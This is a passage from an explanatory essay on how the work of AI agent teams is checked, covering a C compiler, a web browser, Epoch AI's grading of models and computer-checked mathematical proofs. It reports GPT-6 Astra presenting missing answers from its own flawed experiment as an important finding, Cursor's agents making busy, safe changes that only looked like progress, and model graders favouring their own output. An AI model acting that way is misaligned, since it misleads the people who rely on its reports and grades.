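Most benchmark problems call for small changes; the human fixes in METR's sample averaged about 17 lines. In early 2026, two companies had teams of agents write large programs from scratch. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used hundreds of agents to write a web browser.

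| | C compiler | Web browser |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 16 | Hundreds |
| Time | About two weeks | Close to a week |
| Code written | About 100,000 lines | More than a million lines |
| Did it build? | Yes | Not when Cursor announced it, but yes after later repairs |
| What it could do | Compile the Linux 6.9 kernel for three families of processor | Display real web pages, with visible faults |

The browser was by far the larger achievement by number of agents or lines of code, but it would not compile when a developer who blogs as embedding-shapes downloaded the code soon after the announcement. He could not find a version that compiled among the previous 100 either. Willison later built a repaired version, which displayed readable pages with obvious glitches. The week of commits had produced real software, but nobody could have told from the commits whether it worked.

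Carlini's compiler did better, and he published a list of its shortcomings. The compiler relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. His demonstration also used GCC's tools for the last stages of producing a program. The code his compiler generated ran more slowly than the code GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off. Outsiders soon found that on some machines it could not compile "Hello, world", the usual first program for beginners, because it did not find the standard files the program needs. An experienced user would work around this in a minute, but it is a striking fault in a compiler that passed about 99% of a demanding set of tests.

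Neither project shows how much the agents gained from one another. Carlini's agents had no manager and did not exchange messages. Each claimed a task by writing a small file in a shared folder, then merged its code with the others'. This worked while there were many separate failing tests to fix. When the agents turned to the Linux kernel, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the kernel and the new compiler only a random selection of files, so that different agents met different bugs. A good part of the result is therefore due to his tests.

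In Cursor's first attempts at coordination, agents with equal status avoided the difficult parts and kept making small, safe changes. The project went for long periods without progress, which would have been easy to miss in a log because the agents were busy and each change may have been sensible. Cursor then separated planners, which created tasks, from workers, which carried them out, and reported much better progress. It did not publish a comparison with one agent given the same amount of computation.

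### Experts with their own standard

A research report has no equivalent of compiling, so someone has to read it. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work, with staff grading the results against what they expect of employees. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

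Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They argue that this is still a failing mark, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, since the models may have met the easier requirements and left a person to find and repair the hard parts.

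One failure resembles the performative activity described in earlier sections. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do. The experiment and its numbers were real, so a check that the agent had run the experiment would have passed, but someone who read only the write-up would have learned something false.

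Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble identifying the main findings.

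These are a few tasks from one small organisation, and some of the requirements reflect its tastes. In October, Fable 5.1 lost marks for a cluttered chart that didn't follow the style of the examples it was given, though another employer might have accepted it. Models can meet the standard on simpler work. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt on a basic charting task, so Epoch dropped that task from the evaluation, and its staff now partly automate that step.

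Grading by hand takes a lot of time, but having a model do it can bias the results. Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. If the reviewer in an agent team runs on the same model as the writer, its approval is probably worth even less than the approvals that Srinivasan and colleagues found unreliable.

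### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In a language such as Lean, an author writes each step of a proof in a form that a program can verify. The program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. The quality of the prose and the reputation of the author, whether human or AI, don't affect the result.

On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of class groups in number theory. A team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems. This is a very clear case of substantive work by an agent team, because we can know the theorems are true without reading the agents' messages.

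OpenAI's effort on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was much larger. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", or develop an infinite value after a finite time. According to TekCrispy's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved a Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI says an internal model proved that it can. As of 9 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, had not accepted the proof. Cole's *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (2026) reports that, by the company's figures, 10,000 agents ran for 88 hours and then spent 17 hours on formal verification. If all of them ran throughout the first stage, they did 880,000 agent-hours of work, or about a century of continuous work by one agent.

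A proof checker leaves one job for people, which is to make sure that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every whole number above 5 has a certain property but accidentally writes "every whole number that is both above 5 and below 5". No such number exists, so the statement is true whatever the property is. The checker will correctly accept a proof of it, but that proof doesn't establish the intended claim.

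Reviewers can fall behind on checking formal statements when proofs arrive in bulk. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% fully solved the problem and another 27% solved special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but a few days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

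### What a proof doesn't tell about the team

A checked proof shows that the work achieved something, because a theorem that lacked a proof now has one, but it doesn't show whether the agents needed to talk to one another. Important theorems don't always require a team. OpenAI says that a single agent produced almost all of the 372 results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, far too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents.

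That doesn't prove that the Navier–Stokes team was unnecessary. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get those 372 results, and Navier–Stokes may be harder than any of them. But a large group can succeed without any useful communication. Suppose each of 10,000 agents works alone and has only a 0.05% chance of finding a proof (an invented figure). The chance that at least one succeeds is

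1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000 ≈ 99.3%

The proof checker would then pick out the successful attempt from thousands of failures. A correct proof from 10,000 agents that exchanged many messages therefore wouldn't show that the messages helped. To find out whether they did, OpenAI would have to give the same amount of computation to agents that couldn't communicate and see whether they also found a proof. The comparison would need more than one problem, since either group might succeed or fail by luck.

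The agents may not deserve all the credit. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports an allegation by researchers at New York University and Anthropic that OpenAI used leaked details of their research. The allegation does not affect the proof's validity, but the agents would deserve less credit if a key idea came from outside. Pagano's guidance raises a similar question about the Cohen–Lenstra proof, without any suggestion of impropriety. We can't tell from the finished theorem whether he supplied the decisive idea or merely kept the agents from wasting time.

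A record of the work could help divide the credit, but companies don't always publish one. Only ten of OpenAI's 372 results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the other 362, outsiders can check the mathematics but can't study how the model arrived at it.
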